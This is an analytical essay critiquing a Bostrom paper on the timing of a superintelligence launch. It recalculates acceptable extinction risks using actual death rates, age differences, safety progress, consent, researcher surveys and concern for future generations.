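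Winning political support is another obstacle. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of several rival companies backed Amodei's September proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China denounced the plan as a Cold War tactic. One commenter on Bostrom's paper considered a pause difficult but feasible, and doubted that institutions could stay competent through a very long one, which might last decades. Bostrom sees some room for a narrower agreement. If American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems came within reach, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle.

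## Combine people who have different stakes

For the average person alive today, launching now is better than waiting only if the extinction risk is below about 6%, assuming actual death rates and a risk that falls by a tenth each year. The threshold is 48% for an 85-year-old American man and zero for a 20-year-old American woman. Averaging hides this conflict because it adds their years of life together and produces a single best launch date for both.

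### A threshold for each age

The now-or-later formula also works for one person if her own chance of dying this year replaces the population average. The table uses 2023 US death rates from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*. Every year counts equally, everyone has 1,400 years of life after a success, and the risk falls by a tenth each year. The waits are calculated from a starting risk of 50%.

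| Age | Threshold, women | Threshold, men | Best wait, women | Best wait, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 0.5% | 30.0 years | 26.5 years |
| 30 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 25.3 years | 22.5 years |
| 50 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 16.5 years | 14.0 years |
| 70 | 12% | 17% | 7.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 85 | 41% | 48% | 1.2 years | 0.5 years |

The youngest women have no threshold because only 0.044% of them die in a year, which is less than the 0.07% that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts the yearly chance of dying at age 20 at 0.0714%, or one in 1,400, for both sexes together. The typical 20-year-old American therefore already has about the death rate that Bostrom assumes. People that age need the launch only because their death rate will rise later, so they can wait for a safer one.

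People of different ages hardly disagree when the alternative is never launching. A 20-year-old American has 59.7 years left on average and an 85-year-old has 6.7, so the highest extinction risks they would accept in a now-or-never choice are 95.7% and 99.5%. They disagree about when to launch, and the next table shows how much is at stake for each by giving the average remaining years of a 20-year-old woman and an 85-year-old man.

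| Launch date | Risk at launch | Woman aged 20 | Man aged 85 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| In 4 years | 33% | 943 | 593 | 768 |
| In 15 years | 10% | 1,257 | 41 | 649 |
| In 30 years | 2% | 1,347 | 6 | 676 |

If only these two people counted, launching in just under four years would give the highest average. That is much too early for her and too late for him. Under the rising death rate used earlier, the best wait for the whole population is roughly fifteen years, but he has only a 3% chance of living that long.

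The gap narrows when people are impatient for a better life. With a 3% discount rate and a doubling of quality of life, the woman's threshold rises to 11%, while the man's stays at 48%. These figures are for the United States, and the thresholds would be higher in countries with higher death rates at each age.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Bostrom thinks that, other things equal, the best launch date is earlier for people who are old, sick, poor or miserable than for people who are secure and comfortable. He then adds prioritarianism, a principle common in public policy that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. The worse off have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and those who are old or ill can't wait for better odds. Giving them priority therefore makes the best overall date earlier.

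Giving some people priority replaces the average death rate in the formula with a weighted one. Suppose a tenth of the population has a 5% chance of dying this year and everyone else has a 0.29% chance, which gives the actual average of 0.76%. If the interests of the first group count double, the weighted rate is 1.15% and the now-or-later threshold rises from 6.1% to 9.2%. If they count five times as much, the threshold rises to 15%. Priority has to be strong to change the threshold as much as Bostrom's choice of death rate did.

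The argument also requires poor people to have fewer years left to live, on average, than rich people. Bostrom says they do, even though poor countries have younger populations. He says life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest, but the gap in average remaining years is much smaller.

American data show a similar pattern among people of the same age. The survival figures that Arias and colleagues publish for ages 50 to 55 give a now-or-later threshold of 9.6% for American Indians and Alaska Natives, 5.5% for Black Americans, 3.6% for white Americans and 1.2% for Asian Americans. Groups that die younger have more reason to hurry, and the highest threshold here is eight times the lowest.

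Poverty without a higher death rate is a much weaker reason to want an early launch. Suppose two 30-year-old Americans have the same chance of dying, but success would make life ten times better for one and only a tenth better for the other. Without discounting, their thresholds are 1.1% and 0.6%, because a few more years of poverty matter little beside 1,400 good years. At a 3% discount rate, the thresholds are 21% and 2.5%. So the claim that poor people should want an early launch because their lives are hard depends mostly on impatience, and also on the benefits reaching them.

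### Deciding who is worse off

Age makes the principle harder to apply, because an old person can seem unlucky for having little time left or lucky for having lived so long. Bostrom considers several measures.

Giving priority to the worse off makes the best date sooner if they are the people with the fewest years remaining, who are old, and later if they are the people who have lived the fewest years so far, who are children. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and there is one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less. Their claims seem equal, which suggests that the measure should be the total length of a life.

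On that third measure, Bostrom argues that priority still favours an earlier launch, at least in rich countries. He extrapolates past gains in life expectancy and concludes that people around 80 may have the shortest total lives, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. (He leaves the answer for poor countries open, since many children there die in infancy.)

At 2024 death rates, however, a 20-year-old American would live to 79.7 on average and an 80-year-old to 89.4, because the 80-year-old has already survived the dangers that kill some people earlier. Medical progress would have to add almost ten years to the young person's life before the 80-year-old could expect the shorter life. That could happen over six decades, but it is far from certain. For most of the groups that Arias and colleagues track, American life expectancy in 2024 had only just returned to its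 pre-pandemic level, and Olshansky's study found that gains in the longest-lived countries have slowed since 1990. Progress on that scale would also lower death rates before a launch, which would weaken the case for hurrying.

The measure supports Bostrom more firmly if a cure for ageing is coming even without superintelligence. If the cure arrives in 30 years, people who would die before then miss centuries of life that everyone else gets. That makes them by far the worst off, and only an early launch could get them a cure in time.

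Bostrom assigns priority according to how people would fare without a launch. A prioritarian could instead look at how their lives actually turn out. The shortest lives in any of these scenarios belong to children and young adults whom a failed launch kills, and an 85-year-old who dies waiting has lived several times as long. Suppose each outcome counts by the logarithm of the total years a person ends up living, so that a year matters more in a short life than in a long one. For the woman of 20 and the man of 85, the best date then moves from just under four years away to about five and a half. Priority to the worse off can therefore lengthen the wait as well as shorten it. (The "full cup" view, on which years beyond about 70 add little, lengthens it further.)

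### Children and parents

People also care about each other. A grandmother might want a later launch than would suit her alone, because her grandchildren can wait decades for a safer one. Bostrom points out that the grandchildren may also want an earlier launch for her sake, and he expects the two effects roughly to cancel. If old people's interests have priority, he thinks their concern for younger relatives would shift the best date slightly later.

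Such concern reduces the conflict even if it leaves the average unchanged. An 85-year-old woman has a threshold of 41% and her 20-year-old granddaughter has none. If each cares as much about the other as about herself, both have a threshold of 26%. A grandmother who cares equally about herself and four such granddaughters has a threshold of 12%. Tables based on narrow self-interest therefore probably exaggerate how much relatives would disagree.

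### When some die so that others live

Averaging also leaves out how survival is spread across people, so a 97% chance of extinction counts the same as the deal described earlier, which certainly kills 97% of people for the benefit of the rest. The commenter who proposed that deal thought it would be horrible even if a lottery picked the survivors, so that everyone faced the same risk, and even if the lottery picked whole circles of relatives and friends, to keep families together.

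The objection applies to the later models too. A launch on the best date with a 10% risk of killing everyone has the same average as a launch that is certain to kill one person in ten. Curvature over lifespan doesn't distinguish the two launches, because if a fair lottery decides who dies in the second, each person has the same chance of the same lifespans in both.

Bostrom fairly replies that the simple model shows a gain in life expectancy, not an acceptable risk. But when he discusses distribution, he considers who is badly off before the launch, and doesn't say how to compare outcomes in which everyone shares one fate with outcomes in which some die and others live. Egalitarians who dislike the deal because it gives people unequal lifespans should prefer the gamble in which everyone shares one fate, even though it is the one that could end humanity.

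Waiting also sacrifices some people for the benefit of others. Under the climbing death rate, about 14% of the people alive today, most of them old, would die during the 15-year wait that is best for the average person. The survivors would then face a risk of 10% instead of 50%. Anyone who objects to sacrificing some people for others has to explain why waiting is different.

One possible answer is that disease kills the people who die during a delay, while the launch would kill the people who die in a catastrophe. Many people think killing is worse than letting die. Bostrom draws a similar contrast between killing people at random and allowing technology to advance. But developers would have to act to launch and would only refrain from acting during a delay, so the distinction seems to count against launching. If a death caused by the launch counted twice as much as a death from disease,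 the now-or-later threshold would fall from 6.1% to about 3%.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone

The heart patient decides only for herself, but anyone who decides on a launch also decides for other people. This is the main concern of *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025). Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few if any of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström believes the company's models put at risk.

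The comparison leaves out the large benefit in Bostrom's models, which is 1,400 years rather than five minutes. But a large benefit doesn't remove the need for consent, just as good odds don't allow a surgeon to operate on an unwilling patient.

Medical consent is difficult to extend to a whole population. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who points out that if everyone had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead, but under any weaker rule, individuals can't opt out. Häggström concludes that individual consent is the wrong standard here and that AI companies need collective, democratic consent. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he sees neither at present.

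A majority vote would set a lower acceptable risk than an average would. The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, and at American death rates the threshold for a 30-year-old is about 0.5%. If everyone alive voted purely in their own interest, a majority would refuse to launch today at any risk above roughly 0.5%, although launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk up to 6.1%. From a starting risk of 50%, the median person would want to wait about 24 years, compared with 15 for the average. Excluding children would make the median voter older, but even for a 50-year-old the threshold is only 2.9%.

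Voting gives a more cautious result because it counts people equally, however much each has at stake. With a delay, the old would lose most of what they could hope for, and the young would gain a safer launch. Democratic consent would make the decision more legitimate, but not fair to the people who were outvoted. A delay also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it, so neither choice has everyone's consent. But voters can end a delay they come to regret, while nobody can reverse an extinction.

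The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the largest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. Häggström doesn't give a figure for himself, but says the risk he would accept is far below the current one, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system.

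He also warns against applying such a figure to one product at a time. If each new model carried a 2% risk, 35 releases would bring the total risk to just over 50%. The same warning applies to every threshold calculated from Bostrom's model, which treats the launch as a single event. A 6% limit would have to cover the whole transition to superintelligence, including every company's releases.

### What people say they would accept

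Surveys could show how much risk people are willing to take for longer or richer lives, but no sound survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured this. The nearest attempts either measured something else or lacked a proper sample.

An online vote called *Should we build ASI* comes closest in wording. It describes a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance that every human dies. In the utopia, all diseases are cured, people live as long as they want and everyone is richer than the richest person today. Visitors vote on whether to build the technology, which would go ahead only if a majority said yes. The site gives no sample or results with its question, and people who choose to visit it are unlikely to resemble the public.

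Even with a good sample, the answers would be hard to interpret. The question lets people choose only between building the technology and not building it, with no option to wait for a lower risk. On life expectancy alone, people of every age should vote yes, since their now-or-never thresholds are all above 95%. If a majority voted no, it would be unclear whether they cared about something else, such as future generations or the right to refuse, or didn't believe in the utopia.

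Polls with better samples have asked about other things. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. This measures how much risk people see. Their lack of concern doesn't show that they accept the risk, because someone can ignore a danger without having agreed to it in exchange for anything.

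*My hobby running deranged surveys*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes informal polls of a few hundred Americans each. Only 6% thought building superintelligent AI would be a good idea, and 75% thought it would be bad. For AI that improves itself, 12% were in favour and 69% against. These answers suggest broad opposition, but the questions didn't specify a level of risk or a benefit to weigh against it. Commenters on the post also suspected that some people say no to any offer that sounds too good to be true.

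A useful survey would describe a believable benefit of AI, vary the extinction risk between respondents, and ask separately about never launching it and about waiting ten years. It would also record each person's age and health. The models predict that old and young people will answer the first question similarly and the second very differently, so the survey could test whether people's stakes shape what they want.

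## Check the answer before relying on it

The highest acceptable extinction risk can be 97%, 19% or 6% with the same 1,400-year lifespan, so a figure quoted alone means very little. Readers can use five checks to interpret it.

1. **What did the author compare a launch with?** Look for a launch date or a yearly fall in risk. If the calculation has neither, the alternative is probably never launching, and the result can't tell anyone whether to wait.
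2. **Which death rate did the author use?** Multiply it by 8.3 billion people. The answer should be near 63 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's 2.5% gives 208 million.
3. **How likely is the benefit?** Some authors assume that a safe launch ends ageing, while others give it a probability. Check too whether people might get the same benefit without superintelligence. A 50% chance of that halves the now-or-never threshold.
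4. **How fast does the risk fall?** Nobody has measured this, so look for results at several rates.
5. **Who counts?** An average over everyone alive hides the conflict between old and young, and it leaves out everyone born later.

Jones calculates an acceptable risk of 29% for an AI that speeds up growth and halves deaths. He compares adopting the AI with refusing it forever, sets the death rate at 1%, treats the benefits as certain if people survive, and keeps the risk fixed. If his planner could wait while the risk fell by a tenth each year, the same inputs would give a threshold of about 5%. Bostrom's 97% falls to about 6% once waiting is possible and his death rate is corrected, so the two models then give similar results.

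### Which assumptions matter most

The table starts from the 6.1% threshold. That figure assumes that people can wait, that 0.76% of them die each year, that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that every survivor of a launch gets 1,400 years, all counted equally. Each row makes one change.

| Change | Threshold | Pushes towards |
|---|---|---|
| Never launching is the only alternative | 97% | Speed |
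| Only an 85-year-old American man counts | 48% | Speed |
| Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 39% | Speed |
| 2.5% of people die each year | 19% | Speed |
| Treatment arrives 30 years after launch | 17% | Speed |
| 3% discount rate, and life becomes twice as good | 16% | Speed |
| The tenth of people most likely to die count five times as much | 15% | Speed |
| Ordinary deaths double | 12% | Speed |
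| **No change** | **6.1%** | – |
| 3% discount rate, and life gets no better | 4.8% | Delay |
| 10% chance that a safe launch ends ageing | 4.7% | Delay |
| Later technology can revive a quarter of the dead | 4.5% | Delay |
| One failure in ten is far worse than death | 3% | Delay |
| A death caused by the launch counts double | 3% | Delay |
| 1% chance that a safe launch ends ageing | 1.4% | Delay |
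| Safety work removes half of the risk a year | 1.0% | Delay |
| Only a 30-year-old American counts | 0.5% | Delay |

With the actual death rate and fast safety progress, the threshold is 1%. Bostrom's death rate alone raises it to 19%, and slow safety progress alone raises it to 39%. Together they raise it to 69%, which is more than the sum of their separate effects. An author could therefore get almost any answer by choosing those two inputs, and only the death rate can be checked against population statistics.

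The table leaves out longer lives after a success, because even an endless life would raise the threshold only to 6.7%.

### What researchers think the risk is

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its latest survey dates from December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The mean was about 18%. Researchers disagree widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1% and 25%, with some answers as high as 100%.

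Some prominent researchers have given similar or higher figures. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and deep learning pioneer, said that 10% within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss in a series of interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviewers found people through their own contacts and spoke to a disproportionate number of safety researchers, so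 we can't infer from the series what most researchers think.

The next table uses these answers as the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. It compares Bostrom's constant death rate with the rising one used earlier, assuming that the risk from a launch falls by a tenth each year.

| Risk today | Source of the figure | Best wait, constant 2.5% | Best wait, climbing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
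| 1% | Survey, lower quartile | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Survey, median | Launch now | 3.5 years |
| 18.2% | Survey, mean | Launch now | 7.7 years |
| 25% | Survey, upper quartile | 2.8 years | 9.9 years |
| 50% | Irving | 9.4 years | 14.9 years |

All of these risks are far below 97%, so if Bostrom's lifespans are right, launching is better for people alive today than never launching, even on Irving's estimate. Whether to wait is much less clear, because it depends on the death rate used. Launching now is best in three of the five rows with the constant death rate, but with the more realistic rate it is best only for someone who thinks the risk is about 1%.

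A reader who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean estimate, 18%, rather than the median, because average remaining life falls in proportion to the risk. An 18% risk is just under the threshold calculated with Bostrom's death rate, but three times the threshold calculated with the actual death rate.

### Why a survey answer is not p0

The survey asks about a broader and vaguer event than the one in the models. Its 2023 question, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". If half of a researcher's 10% is for outcomes in which people lose control but still live long and well, the extinction risk is 5%, below the 6.1% threshold. If those people would instead live in misery, counting only extinction understates the danger.

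The question also isn't conditional on anyone building superintelligence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build it, and answers 10%. If only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe, her answer implies a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is built. A commenter on Hanania's article argued similarly that AI able to cure all diseases would be much more likely to be able to kill everyone. Another suggested that some optimistic forecasts already allow for governments banning or restricting the technology, in which case those forecasts can't show that restrictions are unnecessary.

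The launch date assumed in a risk estimate also matters. Portfolio reports that the survey's respondents saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Suppose a researcher expects a launch that year to carry a 10% risk, after 16 years in which safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. She must then think that a launch today would carry a risk of about 54%. For that starting risk, the formula gives a best wait of about 15 years under the climbing death rate, close to the 16 she assumed. But if she expects no safety progress before 2042, she must think a launch today would also carry a 10% risk, and you can't tell from the survey's headline numbers which she expects.

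The sample also has problems. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and about 10% responded. Researchers at the biggest AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. But even a perfect sample couldn't show whether researchers are good at forecasting an unprecedented event.

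The result can vary widely depending on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer among the audience before a public event on AI risk at Harvard was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be more worried than most, and the organisers had also changed the question slightly.

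In a different kind of survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their worries, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. That figure is not an estimate of extinction risk, so it can't go into the formula. A researcher can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more about misuse she sees every week. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that a larger group expressed worries about controlling advanced AI.

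### When the risk is already below the threshold

Suppose a developer has good reason to put the extinction risk at 5%. That is below the 6.1% threshold, but the threshold assumes that a year of safety work removes only a tenth of the risk. If six more months of testing would halve the risk, the developer should wait, because the delay would save more than 200 million lives on average, while about 32 million people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

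A low risk therefore isn't enough to justify a launch. The developer also needs to know what the next few months of work could achieve, and to reassess this once those months are over.

### Children and the survival of humanity

The analysis so far assumes that only people alive today count, and that they care only about how long and how well they live. Many readers of Bostrom's paper rejected one or both assumptions. These readers dispute the moral premise, so better data on death rates or safety progress would not answer their objections.

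One commenter wrote that ordinary people want happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand, and that counting life-years leaves these out. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He repeated his point that concern for children and concern for parents pull in opposite directions, and added that AI might help people understand the world by explaining it better. He didn't address the wish for the world to continue, which he wrote would need the analysis of extinction risk that he had "(lamely)" set aside.

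How much the omission matters depends on how much people care about humanity's survival. Suppose a woman of average life expectancy values that survival, whether or not she lives to see it, as much as a certain number of good years for herself. The table adds that value to the running example, with actual death rates and safety progress of 10% a year.

| What humanity's survival is worth to her | Now or never | Now or later | Best wait from 50% risk | Risk at launch |
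|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 6.1% | 14.9 years | 10% |
| 140 years of her life | 88% | 5.6% | 15.5 years | 10% |
| 1,400 years | 49% | 3.2% | 20 years | 6% |
| 14,000 years | 9% | 0.6% | 34 years | 1.4% |

Even a willingness to die for humanity may not overturn the now-or-never result. If someone would just barely give up her remaining 40 years to save humanity, which most people would call heroic, its survival is worth 40 years to her. The threshold is still 94%, because the lifespan she could gain is so much longer. But if she would turn down 1,400 years of life rather than let humanity end, she should accept no more than half the risk that Bostrom's formula allows.

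Commenters disagreed about where most people would fall in this table. One critic suggested asking a politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. The critic was confident that practically any politician would call this a catastrophe, even though nobody alive would lose any years of life.

On the other side, a commenter argued that most people care mainly about people who already exist, such as their family and friends. The commenter cited falling birth rates, a political debate that is almost entirely about the living, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked the most straightforward version of the question did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The critic pointed out that governments expect their policies to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on nuclear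 waste and climate change than on amenities for the current population, and often leave later generations with large debts. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

This evidence shows that people prioritize the living, but it supports neither the top row of the table nor the bottom one. People can have few children and still want humanity to continue, and they can think extinction is very bad without thinking it uniquely bad. A presentist calculation is a reasonable approximation for people near the top of the table but a poor one for people near the bottom, and nobody has measured how many people are in each group.

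Critics also called the presentist standpoint sociopathic, which is unfair to people who hold it out of concern for others. As one defender pointed out, some people who devote much of their lives to altruism sincerely believe that helping people who exist matters more than creating new happy people. Another commenter, who favours faster AI development, objected that giving full weight to perhaps 10²³ future people would make the eight billion alive today count for almost nothing. This is a good reason not to count only the far future, but it doesn't justify ignoring it. The middle rows of the table count both present and future people. The same commenter admitted that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

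### Other things people may want

Some objections that sound moral are about the model's inputs. One commenter pointed out that many people, religious or not, find ageless life repellent. Another listed harms that fast AI development could do to people alive today, such as mass unemployment and concentrated power.

The quality weight can include both concerns. If life after a success were only half as good as life now, the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97% to 94%, and the now-or-later threshold from 6.1% to 5.5%. The changes are small because 1,400 years at half the quality are still worth far more than 40 years at today's quality. But for someone who doesn't want the extra centuries, most of the benefit disappears, and the calculation should leave those years out instead of giving them a slightly lower weight.

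### The gambles of earlier generations

Another objection is that, by presentist reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on faint hopes of immortality. This is also an objection to the moral premise, because few people would accept that consequence.

Under the formula, when the chance of 1,400 years of life is very small, the acceptable extinction risk is about 34 times that chance, because success would add 1,360 years, which is 34 times the 40 that people have anyway. An emperor who thought his alchemist's elixir had a one-in-a-million chance of working could accept an extinction risk of about one in 29,000. If he thought the chance was 1%, he could accept a 25% risk.

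Suppose that 20 generations in a row each faced such a gamble, with a 1% chance of very long life and an extinction risk of just under 25%. Each would have had a presentist reason to accept it, but humanity's chance of surviving all 20 would have been about 0.3%. Nobody alive today would have wanted their ancestors to reason this way.

A presentist can reply that earlier generations had no good reason to give any elixir a 1% chance, whereas the case for AI-driven medicine has some evidence behind it. That answers the historical example but not the objection to presentism itself. If presentism were the only rule, a generation with good evidence for a 1% chance should take the gamble, which seems a strong reason not to use it as the only rule.

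Bostrom told commenters that he would not argue that the presentist standpoint is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which moral theories each have a share of the votes. He also said that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a position, and that his earlier papers did the same for the impersonal standpoint. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but not to act on its result alone.

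The critic also claimed that the premises settle the answer in advance. If only the living count and only AI can make them immortal, the critic argued, then of course humanity should gamble everything, and the rest is "fancy dress-up work". This objection to the arithmetic is only half right. Those premises do lead almost directly to the 97% threshold. But the arithmetic also gives results that few readers would have guessed. With the same premises and the option of waiting, the threshold is 6.1%, and someone who puts today's risk at 50% should wait about 15 years.

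### When readers take a condition for advice

Someone who accepts the arithmetic, the inputs and the premise could still worry about how people will use the result. A commenter predicted that people would use Bostrom's paper as a "motte-and-bailey", making a bold claim and then retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here would be that AI development should speed up, and the modest one that a certain calculation gives a certain answer. Bostrom called this plausible. He said it happens with much of his writing, and that he has no particular talent for staying "on message".

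Critics blamed the paper's wording as well as its readers. It opens by stating that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery, without adding that this holds only if we count just the people alive today. When one critic complained that the main assumption should have come first, Bostrom asked whether it could be more prominent than in the title, which mentions "existing people". The critic answered that existing people care about the future too, so readers can't tell from the title that the paper leaves this concern out. The abstract names the person-affecting stance in its second sentence, but a reader new to the term could easily miss what it excludes.

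Häggström goes further and calls Bostrom's statement of his limited standpoint "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer objections by saying he was only showing where one view leads. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now while postponing the one that counts future generations, perhaps until after a catastrophe. Bostrom's own note that the second analysis "might never get done" strengthens the complaint.

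Häggström doesn't dispute the arithmetic, and he accepts the most doubtful input, radical life extension after a success, because he thinks its prospects "do look excellent". He objects to the moral premise and to how people may use the result. He cares about future generations, which Bostrom's analysis leaves out. He also thinks most people's preferences are far from the ones Bostrom assumes. He expects that an average person, if asked what risk of death in an AI catastrophe would be worth a life of 1,000 years, would dismiss the question as absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

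He may be right, but this is a guess, and such a reply could also mean that people don't believe the offer. Häggström anticipates the response that people are confused about what they really want, so a wise planner should give them long lives anyway. He calls this paternalism and rejects it when it involves a 95% chance that everyone dies.

Bostrom's basic timing table favours an immediate launch at a 95% risk only if safety work achieves nothing. If the risk falls by even 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 17 years. Häggström's description of the paper as mostly in favour of rushing is a fairer summary of its main tables, although much of the case for rushing depends on the overstated death rate.

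Häggström also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Bostrom replied to a similar comment that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who should make it, just as a patient can use a doctor's calculation and still decide for herself. He expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, and thinks the practical question is how different people might want to influence them.

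Häggström says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him "nightmares". He had a similar fear in 2016 about Bostrom's earlier work, which favoured caution. Bostrom had argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, and Häggström worried that politicians might take this literally. So his concern is partly that officials might treat any expected-value calculation as an instruction, whether it favours caution or speed.

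He was especially worried that the paper would encourage Amodei to press ahead. Amodei has since called for slower development, so that fear has not come true so far. Other readers may still remember only the largest number, but quoting it with its conditions could make that less likely. A launch raises average lifespan at any extinction risk below 97% if only people alive today count, every year of life counts equally, a safe launch gives them 1,400 years, and the alternative is never launching.
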